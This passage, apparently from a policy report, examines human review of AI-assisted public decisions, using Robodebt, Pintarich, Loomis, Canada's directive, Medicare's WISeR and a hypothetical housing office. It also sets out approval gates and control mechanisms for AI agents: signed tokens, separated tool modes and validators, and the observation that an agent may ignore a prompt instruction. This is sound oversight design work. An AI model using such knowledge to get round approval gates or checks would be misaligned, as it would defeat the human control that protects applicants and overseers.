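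Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of 500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100 a fortnight. The software averages her annual income of 13,000 to 500 a fortnight, so it reduces each payment by 200 and issues a demand for 2,600. She owes nothing, because she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed.

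The legislation based the benefit on income in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The government conceded in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was invalid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of around A$751 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method didn't fit the legislation.

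Robodebt used no AI. The averaging was a software rule that anyone could follow by hand, and it gave the same wrong answer every time. Section 6A could not make the debts lawful, because it treats the computer's decision as the Secretary's, and the Secretary had no power to demand money that people didn't owe. A ban on automating discretion wouldn't have prevented the debts either, since calculating a debt involves no choice between outcomes. Germany's requirement of separate legal permission for automation might have prevented them, but only if lawmakers had examined the formula as well as the general idea of automating debt recovery.

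### A letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich* casts doubt on the office's second premise, that the official signed, even though it looks the safest of the three. In that case, a letter went out in an official's name although nobody had reached the conclusion it stated.

In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. After speaking to both men, a tax officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter with a deputy commissioner's name at the bottom. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. A bank that had seen the letter lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later treated his request as still open and eventually waived only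 a small part of the interest.

The officer told the court that he hadn't read the letter before it went out and hadn't expected it to mention interest. He also believed he lacked the authority to waive more than $75,000, although legally he had it.

Two of the three appeal judges ruled for the tax office, although they agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle the whole account. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they required a valid decision to involve both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Pintarich's letter met only the second requirement. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The institute's commentator found the debate about what counts as a decision "intellectually engaging" but of no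 practical help in running a modern tax system.

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He compared the case to that of an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it without checking. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking.

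The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such mismatches would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence to prove one. Kerr doubted they would stay rare as officials relied more on automated systems. Developments since 2018 support Kerr's doubt, because an AI agent can now write the whole letter, whereas the 2014 template only filled in fields.

The majority's test is also much more useful to agencies than to the people who deal with them. If the housing office's software sent an acceptance that no officer had approved, and the applicant gave up her old flat, the office could argue under the majority's test that it never decided to accept her. Good step records would help the office by proving that nobody had opened the draft, whereas the tax office had to prove this through its officer's testimony. Under Kerr's approach, the acceptance would count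 as a decision until the office lawfully corrected it. A refused applicant gains little from the majority's test, because she would win only a finding that her application is still pending.

The judgment is limited because both sides accepted that waiving the interest required a decision, and the majority acknowledged that its description of a decision might not suit every legal question. A provision like section 6A also avoids the problem for the decisions it covers.

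Unlike the tax officer, Officer 14 saw the refusal and chose to approve it. An Australian court would probably find that she had reached a conclusion, however quickly. That finding would be harder to make about an officer who approves 50 drafts with one click, since she may not know which are refusals.

### Deciding in name only

The third premise, that signing is deciding, is weak here because an officer can reach a conclusion without exercising the judgement the law expects of her. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) discusses existing legal principles that could apply when officials defer too readily to software, though it notes that courts had not yet used them for this purpose.

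An older English case, *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), suggests how one of these principles might work. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that the law gave to the housing minister. A housing office that told its officers to follow every urgency score would be open to the same objection, but an officer who considered each file and usually agreed with the score would not be.

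The time an official spent on a case can be evidence of whether they lawfully decided it, as it can in data protection law. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), an Australian minister personally cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on the hundreds of pages of papers for both cases. The Full Federal Court concluded that he could not have given the cases the active thought the law required, and set the cancellations aside. Officer 14's file was much shorter, but she did not open any of it.

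Courts generally accept that ministers sign decisions prepared by other people and read only a two-page summary of the file, and the office could cite this practice in its defence. But the civil servant who wrote the summary has professional duties and can answer questions about it, and the minister usually has some idea of how reliable the department's work is. An officer who relies on an AI agent's draft has a comparable basis for trust only if somebody has found out how often such drafts are wrong.

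### The duty to inquire

English law already has a rule about gathering information before deciding, which comes from the House of Lords' 1976 ruling in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had to select pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could do this in time and ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools.

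The education secretary lost. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty also covers AI recommendations. The UK's statutory safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result, so the common law must cover those cases. Huq's main claim is that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must look depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

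For the housing office, this would mean finding out whether the urgency model was built for decisions like these and how often the extraction model misreads payslips. An officer can't do that in 17 minutes per case, so the office would have to test the systems before using them, repeat the tests when a version changes, and tell its officers about the errors it finds.

Huq and the legal scholar Paul Craig disagree about how strictly courts should check such inquiries. At present, the authority decides what to look into, and under the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The court explained in a 2014 judgment on the reburial of Richard III that it can't intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Craig argues in *Administrative Law* (2025) that the duty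 to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He questions whether *Wednesbury* is adequate, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient. What an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances, and if it relies substantially on an AI recommendation, the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision. Courts could then demand more inquiry without changing the threshold for intervening.

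Suppose the office tested the extraction model on 500 payslips and it read 490 correctly, but none of the 500 included a back payment. At that error rate, about 20 of the 1,000 applications a month would have a wrong pay figure. Under *Wednesbury*, the office would probably win, because a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with 98%. A court using Craig's closer review could ask whether the test was good enough for decisions about people's homes, and one-off payments such as back payments are common enough that the court might well decide it was not. If the office had done no testing, it could easily lose under either approach. Huq is therefore right that courts can intervene in the worst cases under the current standard, but an office with a mediocre test would be largely free to carry on.

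The refused applicant may have a simpler argument, because the duty to inquire also covers the facts of her own case. The office had her payslip, her income was the only ground for refusal, and checking it would have taken about a minute. English courts can also overturn some decisions for a plain mistake of fact. Under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the mistake must concern an existing, objectively verifiable fact, the person affected must not be responsible for the mistake, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning. If the rules on income clearly exclude back pay, she has a good chance of meeting those conditions without proving anything about AI.

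### A judge and a risk score

*State v. Loomis* (2016), an American sentencing case, concerned how far a decision-maker may rely on a score whose workings are secret. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The judge had seen ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and gave Loomis's high risk as one reason for ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the ratings denied him due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

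The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the tool. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

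These limits are sensible but hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that the score had not determined it. Not even the judge can check this, because he never considered the case without having seen the score. Requiring independent reasons has the same weakness as Colorado's rules, because a score can determine the outcome even when the rest of the file also supports it.

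The required warnings may not change much either, since the hiring and lending professionals in the European experiment adopted some of a biased AI's discrimination despite a warning. *Loomis* is only a rough guide for a housing office, because it concerned a criminal court in one US state. But an office could copy the rule on independent reasons and strengthen it by having officers record their reasons before they see the score.

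### Federal rules and the official record

An official's signature on a US agency's regulation affects everyone the regulation covers. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires the agency to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its final choice. Courts then review that choice against the administrative record, the material before the agency when it decided.

In 2026 a dispute developed over AI's part in this process. ProPublica reported in January that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes uses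 that come before any drafting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with this help.

The legal risk comes from the duty of reasoned decision-making. A court asks whether the agency's stated reasons fit the evidence and whether the agency answered the significant comments. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that it generally isn't possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This matters less than it may seem, because nobody can observe how an official reaches a conclusion either. A model-drafted rule could pass the court's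 test if officials checked the reasons and can defend them. It would fail if the explanation cited a study that doesn't exist, whoever wrote it.

It is less clear whether the record must show that an agency used AI. Two Supreme Court rulings from the same dispute over livestock market charges support different answers. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. An agency could argue that its AI tool is just another assistant. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the court held that nobody should normally question an official about how he reached his conclusion. Agencies also usually leave internal drafts, such as a junior lawyer's, out of the record, and a model's draft looks much like one of these.

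But the assistants in 1936 were people who had read the evidence. If a tool sorts 20,000 comments and officials read only its totals and a few examples, they are basing their decision on the tool's output instead of the comments. Suppose the tool wrongly files 400 comments (2%) as duplicates or general expressions of support, and one of them contains the only data on how the rule would affect small airports. The agency won't answer that comment, and a court that sees only the final explanation may not learn why. There is some precedent for requiring more disclosure. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), a federal appeals court held that an agency must disclose the full staff studies it relied on, including the parts it wanted to withhold.

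It would make sense to apply that principle to AI that analyses comments or evidence, and to put the tool's version, instructions and classification of each comment in the record. Someone whose comment the tool had misclassified could then find the mistake. The case for disclosing every AI draft is weaker, because the public can judge a finished explanation on its merits, and officials who had to publish every draft might use a chatbot outside the agency's systems instead.

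## Rules for letting a recommendation take effect

An institution with the legal power to automate some decisions still has to choose which ones. If it doesn't, its staff will in practice make that choice by approving recommendations in 40 seconds each. Instead, the institution can write a permission before any case arrives. The permission should name the recommendation, the cases it covers, the official responsible for it, the version of the system, and the events that end the permission. The head of housing has already permitted the housing office to use the extraction model, but that permission doesn't limit what the model's output may settle.

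### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government bases permission on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives each project a percentage score, which determines its level. The score covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, and the level also depends on how long the effects last and how easily someone can reverse them. These are the main rules in the directive's 2023 text:

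| Level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software or a person | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible, short-term | Software or a person | No special approval |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | The deputy head, who runs the department |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

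Other requirements are stricter at higher levels. At least one qualified expert must review a Level II system, and at least two must review a Level IV system. Staff need no special training at Level I, but at Level IV they need recurring courses, and the department must verify that they have taken them. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments approve the assessment in addition to completing and publishing it.

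A housing refusal would probably fall under Level III, because an applicant who misses a flat can't get it back. The top official would have to approve the system first, and an officer would then have to make the final decision.

The directive still applies to a system with a token reviewer, although adding one might seem to take a system outside the rules under European data protection law. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation, even if an officer makes the final decision. During an earlier review, government officials noted that the distinction between recommending and making a decision had confused departments about when the directive applied. The clearer 2023 text covers any system that makes a decision or "a related assessment about a client", which would include the urgency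 score.

The directive has two weaknesses for an office like this one. At Levels III and IV it requires "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision, but it doesn't specify what the person must do, so officer 14's approval might satisfy it. It also assigns one level to the whole system, so an acceptance and a refusal from the same agent get the same treatment, although a mistake in one usually does far more harm than a mistake in the other.

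### Automatic approvals and human refusals

An office can instead set a different rule for each outcome, so that software may accept an application by itself but only a person may refuse one. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people, has used this design in six states since January 2026, in a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Companies under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) use AI to check whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology", while the aim is to move towards automatic approvals wherever possible.

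The design saves officers time on the cases where review matters least. Suppose the housing agent recommends accepting 600 of the month's 1,000 applicants, and in 500 of those cases the pay on the form matches the payslip. If those 500 acceptances take effect automatically and officers spend 14 hours checking a sample, they will have about 32 minutes for each remaining case instead of 17.

Automatic acceptance can still harm other applicants. Wrongly adding someone to the register does little harm by itself, but there are far fewer homes than applicants, so that person may eventually get a flat that should have gone to somebody else, who will never find out. The office could let software add people to the register and have an officer check each file before making an offer.

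This arrangement also means that the officer sees only files the software did not approve, so a file's arrival on her desk is a kind of recommendation even if the screen shows no score. Mixing in some files that would have passed automatically would make it harder for her to assume that each applicant has a problem.

The rule also depends on what counts as a refusal. A WISeR contractor may "dismiss" a request if a patient's insurance number is invalid or the form lacks billing details. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) specifies that nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical necessity. This is reasonable when a doctor has sent the form to the wrong company, but an otherwise good request could be dismissed over a typing error. The housing office should define a refusal by its effect. Closing a file because a document is missing, or suspending someone from the register, leaves the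 applicant without a home just as a refusal does, so it should need an officer too.

### Calculating the value of a review

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the reviewer corrects or introduces errors, and how much harm each error causes. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations, and each review costs $30 in staff time.

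```
errors caught             0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0200 per case
right outcomes changed    0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 per case
net errors prevented                    0.0105 per case
```

If an error costs $5,000, a $30 review prevents about $52 of harm and is worth doing. If an error costs $500, the review prevents about $5 of harm, and the office would do better to spend the money elsewhere. The review breaks even when an error costs about $2,860.

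A wrongful refusal could easily cost a family $5,000 in higher rent, moving costs and lost work. If a wrongful addition to the register costs about $500, the office should review refusals first. An officer's mistakes during review strengthen the case, because wrongly overturning a refusal creates the $500 error rather than the $5,000 one that comes from wrongly overturning an acceptance. The table uses a separate cost for each kind of error and assumes that the officer's rates are the same for refusals and acceptances.

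| The officer reviews | Harm removed | Harm added | Net value after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | $100 | $4.75 | $65.25 |
| One acceptance | $10 | $47.50 | −$67.50 |

On these figures, reviewing acceptances would do more harm than good even if the officers worked for free. But officers might be less likely to overturn an acceptance than a refusal, so an office should measure the two overturn rates separately before relying on this result.

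With the officer's rates above, review adds more errors than it removes when the agent is wrong in fewer than about 2.4% of cases. If a better screen helped her catch 80% of the errors instead of 40%, each review would prevent about $152 of harm, assuming the agent is still wrong in 5% of cases and both kinds of error cost $5,000. Improving the screen may therefore be worth more than hiring another officer.

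A serious objection is that an applicant who meets the income rules has a right to a place on the register, whether or not finding the mistake in her file costs more than $30. Putting a dollar value on harm also tends to undervalue harm to poor people. A wrongly withheld payment of $500 is well below the break-even point, but it may be a family's food for the month. An average error rate of 5% could also hide a rate of 60% among applicants with a back payment.

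Given this objection, an office shouldn't use the calculation to drop a review that the law requires, or to leave a known fault in place because fixing it costs too much. But two officers with 280 hours a month already have to ration their attention, and without a calculation they will probably do it by habit. The calculation is most useful for deciding where to add review beyond the legal minimum, using separate error rates for groups that the system may treat differently.

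### Permission in stages

An error rate of 5% or 2% is a guess until someone has tested the system on the office's own cases. The office could introduce automatic acceptances in three stages, moving to the next only if the results are good enough.

The office would begin with a silent trial, in which the agent writes recommendations on real applications while officers decide as before without seeing them. A third person then examines every case where the agent and the officer disagreed, along with a random sample where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. If 10 of 1,000 recommended acceptances are wrong, the true error rate is very unlikely to be above 2%. At 600 recommended acceptances a month, the office would collect 1,000 in less than two months.

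Officers would then see the recommendations, but only as advice, and would remain responsible for every decision. This stage can reveal problems that a silent trial can't, such as officers who stop opening payslips once a draft is on the screen.

Only then would some acceptances take effect automatically, and an officer would check a random 50 of them each month. Suppose the office suspends automatic acceptance whenever 4 or more of the 50 are wrong. If the error rate stays at 2%, the rule will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 10%, the rule has about a 75% chance of suspending automatic acceptance in the first month. But if the rate rises only to 5%, that chance is about 24%, so the office also needs to add up the results over several months.

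The permission should cover only the version the office tested. It should lapse when the provider changes the model or the office changes the agent's instructions or the income rules. Since models now change often, the office could keep several hundred old cases with known answers and run each new version on them overnight. Until the new version passes, the agent goes back to only giving advice. The office needs a plan for this, because 500 cases a month would suddenly return to the officers.

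For example, the head of housing might sign a permission for the housing office, provided that the council had the legal power to automate these steps and had delegated that power.

| Recommendation | Effective without an officer? | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the applicant for a missing document | Yes | New version, or after 12 months |
| Add to the register, where form and payslip agree | Yes, after all three stages | New version, 4 errors in 50 checks, or after 6 months |
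| Add to the register, where they disagree | No | |
| Refuse, suspend or close an application | No | |
| Offer a home | No | |

By contrast, about a month before WISeR launched in Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software, according to EFF, a digital rights group. CMS didn't delay the launch, so the company announced that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval is a better fallback for patients than automatic refusal, but it leaves requests unreviewed. It also didn't prevent delays, since doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits in March.

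WISeR uses a form of staged permission for doctors. A provider who submits at least 10 requests in an assessment period and has at least 90% of them approved becomes exempt from review for at least a year. The contractor may then ask for documents on up to 10 claims a year to check whether the exemption is still justified. This spares reliable doctors a lot of paperwork, but 10 requests is a small sample. A provider whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time would have about a 38% chance of getting 9 or more of 10 approved.

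### Approval gates in software

A written permission won't stop a refusal from going out if the letter software prints whatever it receives. The query for unapproved letters would find the failure afterwards. An approval gate prevents it, because the case can't pass until the software has confirmed that certain conditions hold. The gate before step 7 could look like this, where H is the hash function from the tamper-evident log:

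```
issue_letter(case, letter, approval) runs only if:
    the officer's signature on the approval is genuine
    approval.case      = case
    approval.text_hash = H(letter)
    approval.officer   is not the drafter
    approval.officer   may decide this kind of case today
    nobody has used this approval before
```

The third condition ties the approval to the exact text. If anyone changes a word after the officer approves the letter, its hash no longer matches and she has to approve it again. The fourth prevents a drafter from approving its own work. The gate also has no rule that approves a draft after a certain time, because an officer's failure to respond doesn't mean she agrees. If a draft sits untouched for five days, the software should send it to another officer.

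*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for writing rules like these. The language is designed for software development, where agents write code and other agents or people review it. The paper's main idea is to separate the policy, which states what must happen, from the mechanism, which makes anything else impossible. An instruction in an agent's prompt, such as "never send a letter without approval", is only a policy, and the agent may ignore it.

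The language divides work into modes, and no two modes may share a tool. In a housing office, the drafting mode might have tools for searching records and writing drafts, while only the reviewing mode could approve a draft. Only the finished text passes between them, so the drafting agent can't transfer any authority with it.

Checkers, which Prifti and colleagues call validators, then examine the work and return "pass", "warn" or "blocker". If enough of them pass it, the system issues a token, a signed electronic permit for one action. Agents don't have the signing key, so they can't make their own tokens. A "warn" sends the work back for a limited number of repair attempts. A "blocker" prevents the system from issuing a token, whatever the other checkers found, and work stops until a person deals with it. If someone pauses the session overnight, the checks run again in the morning, because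 the facts may have changed.

Prifti and colleagues prove that no agent can skip a step in a correctly written process. They assume that agents can't forge signatures, that agents can use only the tools in their current mode, and that every action goes through the system. The last assumption would fail in a housing office where staff could also write a refusal in a word processor and post it themselves.

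Such a gate mainly turns unnoticed errors into visible delays. Prifti and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step process in which each step is wrong 10% of the time. Without independent checking, about 41% of runs would produce an undetected error. With three checkers that each miss 20% of errors and share some blind spots, their formulas give at most about 3% of runs with undetected errors and about 5% that stop and wait for a person. The 41% estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the agents never notice their own mistakes.

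They also tested the approach on real software bugs. Giving agents written instructions for a bug-fixing method brought no improvement, but having software run the same method step by step, with checks, raised the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points. The gain disappeared with a weak model that fixed only about 15% of the bugs by itself. These tests support enforcing the steps, but they can't show the value of human approval, because an automatic benchmark counts a run that stops for a person as a failure.

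A housing office would need to change the language in three ways. First, a person is involved by default only when the checkers find a blocker or still disagree after the repair attempts, so a refusal that satisfied the AI checkers could go out without an officer's involvement. The office could fix this by adding a checker that returns "blocker" for any refusal without an officer's signature. Second, the token identifies the task but not the text, so the office would have to add the text's hash. Third, each mode has a person in charge, but the same person may be in charge of several modes, so a rule against drafters approving their own work needs to apply to people as well as agents.

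The gate's conditions don't make the officer read the file, and her 40-second approval would meet all of them. The office could therefore also make the gate depend on a pay figure she types in from the payslip.

### What an agent may do before the decision

Requiring approval before the office sends its decision letter doesn't control what the agent does at step 5. When the agent asks a landlord for a missing letter, it also reveals that his tenant is applying for another home. If he reacts by ending her tenancy, the office has harmed her before anyone has decided on her application, and later approval can't undo that harm.

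In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. Each organisation still has to choose its own checkpoints.

The housing office could decide which of the agent's actions need approval by asking whether each one can be undone. Searching the council's own records needs no approval, and asking the applicant for a payslip is nearly as harmless. Contacting a landlord or employer should need an officer's approval or the applicant's clear agreement, and the agent should have no tool for changing the register. The agent shouldn't ask for approval at every search, because an officer who clicks "yes" 40 times a day will soon stop reading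 the requests.

### Who refuses, and who gets paid, in WISeR

WISeR covers 13 medical services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask one of six contractors for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. An advance approval is valid for 120 days. A clinician must review every refusal.

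The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that CMS describes the clinicians as making "recommendations for non-payment". In practice, these recommendations are binding unless a resubmission or appeal succeeds. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims must deny a claim if the WISeR contractor refused it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

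The contractors don't necessarily see themselves as having final authority. The head of Humata Health, which runs the reviews in Oklahoma, suggested to Think Global Health that CMS has authority over denials. If the contractor believes that CMS decides, and CMS's system automatically follows the contractor, a patient may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility for the denial.

The way CMS pays the contractors makes this worse. A contractor earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, it gets 25% of what Medicare would typically have spent, after a deduction for savings that earlier checks would have made anyway. Suppose a treatment typically costs Medicare $10,000 and the deduction is 10%:

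```
payment = $10,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × quality multiplier
```

For each refusal, the contractor receives $2,250 if its quality score is 85% or more (a multiplier of 1) and $2,025 if the score is below 60% (a multiplier of 0.9). The worst possible score therefore costs the contractor only $225 per refusal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. A contractor loses the payment if an appeal succeeds, and it must handle any number of resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or end a contract. These safeguards deter wrongful refusals, but if a patient gives up after one, the contractor keeps the money unless an audit finds the mistake. The housing office's officers, by contrast, earn the same whatever they decide. Any organisation that requires a human to make refusals should pay for reviews in a way that doesn't depend on their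 results.

The public knows about WISeR's first months largely because EFF sued CMS for its records. Records released in September show that one request had waited 83 days for an answer and that two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so high refusal rates don't prove that the refusals were wrong.

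Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 more pages on 27 October. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, an article for Newsweek, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three.
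- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters on advance requests at all.
- Virtix, in Washington State, had sent blank or incomplete letters and showed patterns of refusal that CMS questioned.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, did not have its online portal working by 5 February, a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said didn't affect the clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from the other two. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

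Most of these failures were administrative, and simple checks could have prevented some of them. For example, letter software could block any refusal that doesn't state a reason. The letters also show that CMS was supervising its contractors, and as Hanson points out, they don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

The number of refusals reveals little about the main safeguard, the clinician, because it doesn't show how long clinicians spent on each case, what they saw, or how often they disagreed with the software. The Dispute Index reports that EFF doubts clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software. The released records include contracts, audit rules and applications from 66 companies, but EFF still considers it unclear how the AI works and whether there are safeguards against wrongful refusals. CMS could answer much of this by publishing, for each contractor,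 how many refusals the software proposed and how many the clinicians changed, along with the results of its audits.

### Urgent cases

Doctors and patients have complained about WISeR's delays more than about its AI. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), they describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospital association that ran the survey has an interest in the outcome, but CMS's own letters confirm long delays.

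This objection is serious for any approval gate, because a patient in pain experiences a stalled request much like a refusal. WISeR excludes emergency services and has a faster route for patients whose life or health is at risk, but that route still takes up to two days, compared with the usual three. The doctor has to document the urgency, and the contractor decides whether to accept it. Delays would be a bigger problem if CMS extended the programme to air ambulances and cancer treatment, which EFF found listed as possibilities in a June 2025 planning document.

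Some of the delay came from unfinished software and unsent letters, which better preparation could have avoided. But any step that requires a person to act will sometimes make someone wait too long. Hiring more reviewers helps, and so does sending a case to another reviewer when a deadline passes.

In the most urgent cases, it's better to give help first and review it afterwards. Suppose a woman who has fled a violent partner applies to the housing office at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The office could authorize its software in advance to book her a room for three nights, and an officer would decide on Monday whether she qualifies for longer help. The head of housing has already approved the three nights, and they end unless an officer extends them, so this doesn't treat silence as consent. The officer would have to be available on Monday, because otherwise the room would only delay the harm by a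 weekend.

Some people will get a room they aren't entitled to. If three nights cost $300 and going without them does $2,000 of harm to someone who qualifies, giving every urgent applicant a room is the better policy when more than 15% of them qualify.

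## Telling people what part AI played and letting them challenge it

Some wrong refusals will get past any approval gate. The refused applicant is often best able to spot the mistake because she knows, for example, that 700 of the pay on her latest payslip was back pay. But she can use that knowledge only if the housing office tells her which income figure it used and gives her a way to object.

An institution can disclose its use of AI in a public register of its systems, in a notice before a system handles someone's case, or in an explanation of an individual decision.

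| | When the applicant could see it | What it would tell her | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | At any time | The office uses AI to read documents, score urgency and draft decisions | Whether AI affected her result |
| Notice before use | When she fills in the form | An AI model will read her payslip | What figure it will produce |
| Explanation | When the office refuses her | The office recorded her pay as 3,300, and the limit is 3,000 | Whether the same mistake affected other people |

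Only the explanation gives her a number to compare with her payslip. A register is more useful to a housing charity, which might see three clients with the same problem and want to know what system reads the payslips. A notice before use could prevent the mistake if it led her to write "includes 700 back pay" on her form and an officer read it.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that people often don't know when AI affects them, and that gaps between regulators will leave some without redress. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

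### Duties and dates

| Rule | Applies from | Only for solely automated decisions? | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | 5 February 2026 | Yes | Information about the decision, and the chance to comment, obtain human intervention and contest it |
| Australia's privacy-policy rule | 10 December 2026 | No | A general description in the privacy policy |
| California's regulations | 1 January 2027 | In effect, yes | A notice before use, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
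| Colorado's Act | 1 January 2027 | No | A notice before use, then an explanation, correction of data and a human review after an adverse decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably 2 December 2027 | No | An explanation on request |

Australia's rule is the broadest in one respect, because it covers computer programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision as well as programs that make the decision themselves. It applies if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone. The urgency score and the agent's draft would both qualify. The organisation must list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they help with. The rule applies to federal agencies and most larger businesses, but generally not to local councils.

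This rule would do little for the refused applicant. It only requires the organisation to update its privacy policy, so it would give her no right to an explanation or a review. The organisation also decides which of the two lists each decision belongs on, and one with an officer like officer 14 would probably list its refusals as decisions that software only helps with.

The UK's Article 22C gives much stronger rights to fewer people. Under it, the applicant has all the rights listed in the table if officer 14's approval was too slight to count as meaningful involvement, and none of them otherwise. The article sets no deadlines, though the UK GDPR's general one-month limit for answering requests probably applies. English housing law separately lets people ask a council to review its decision that they don't qualify for the register, whether a person or an AI made it.

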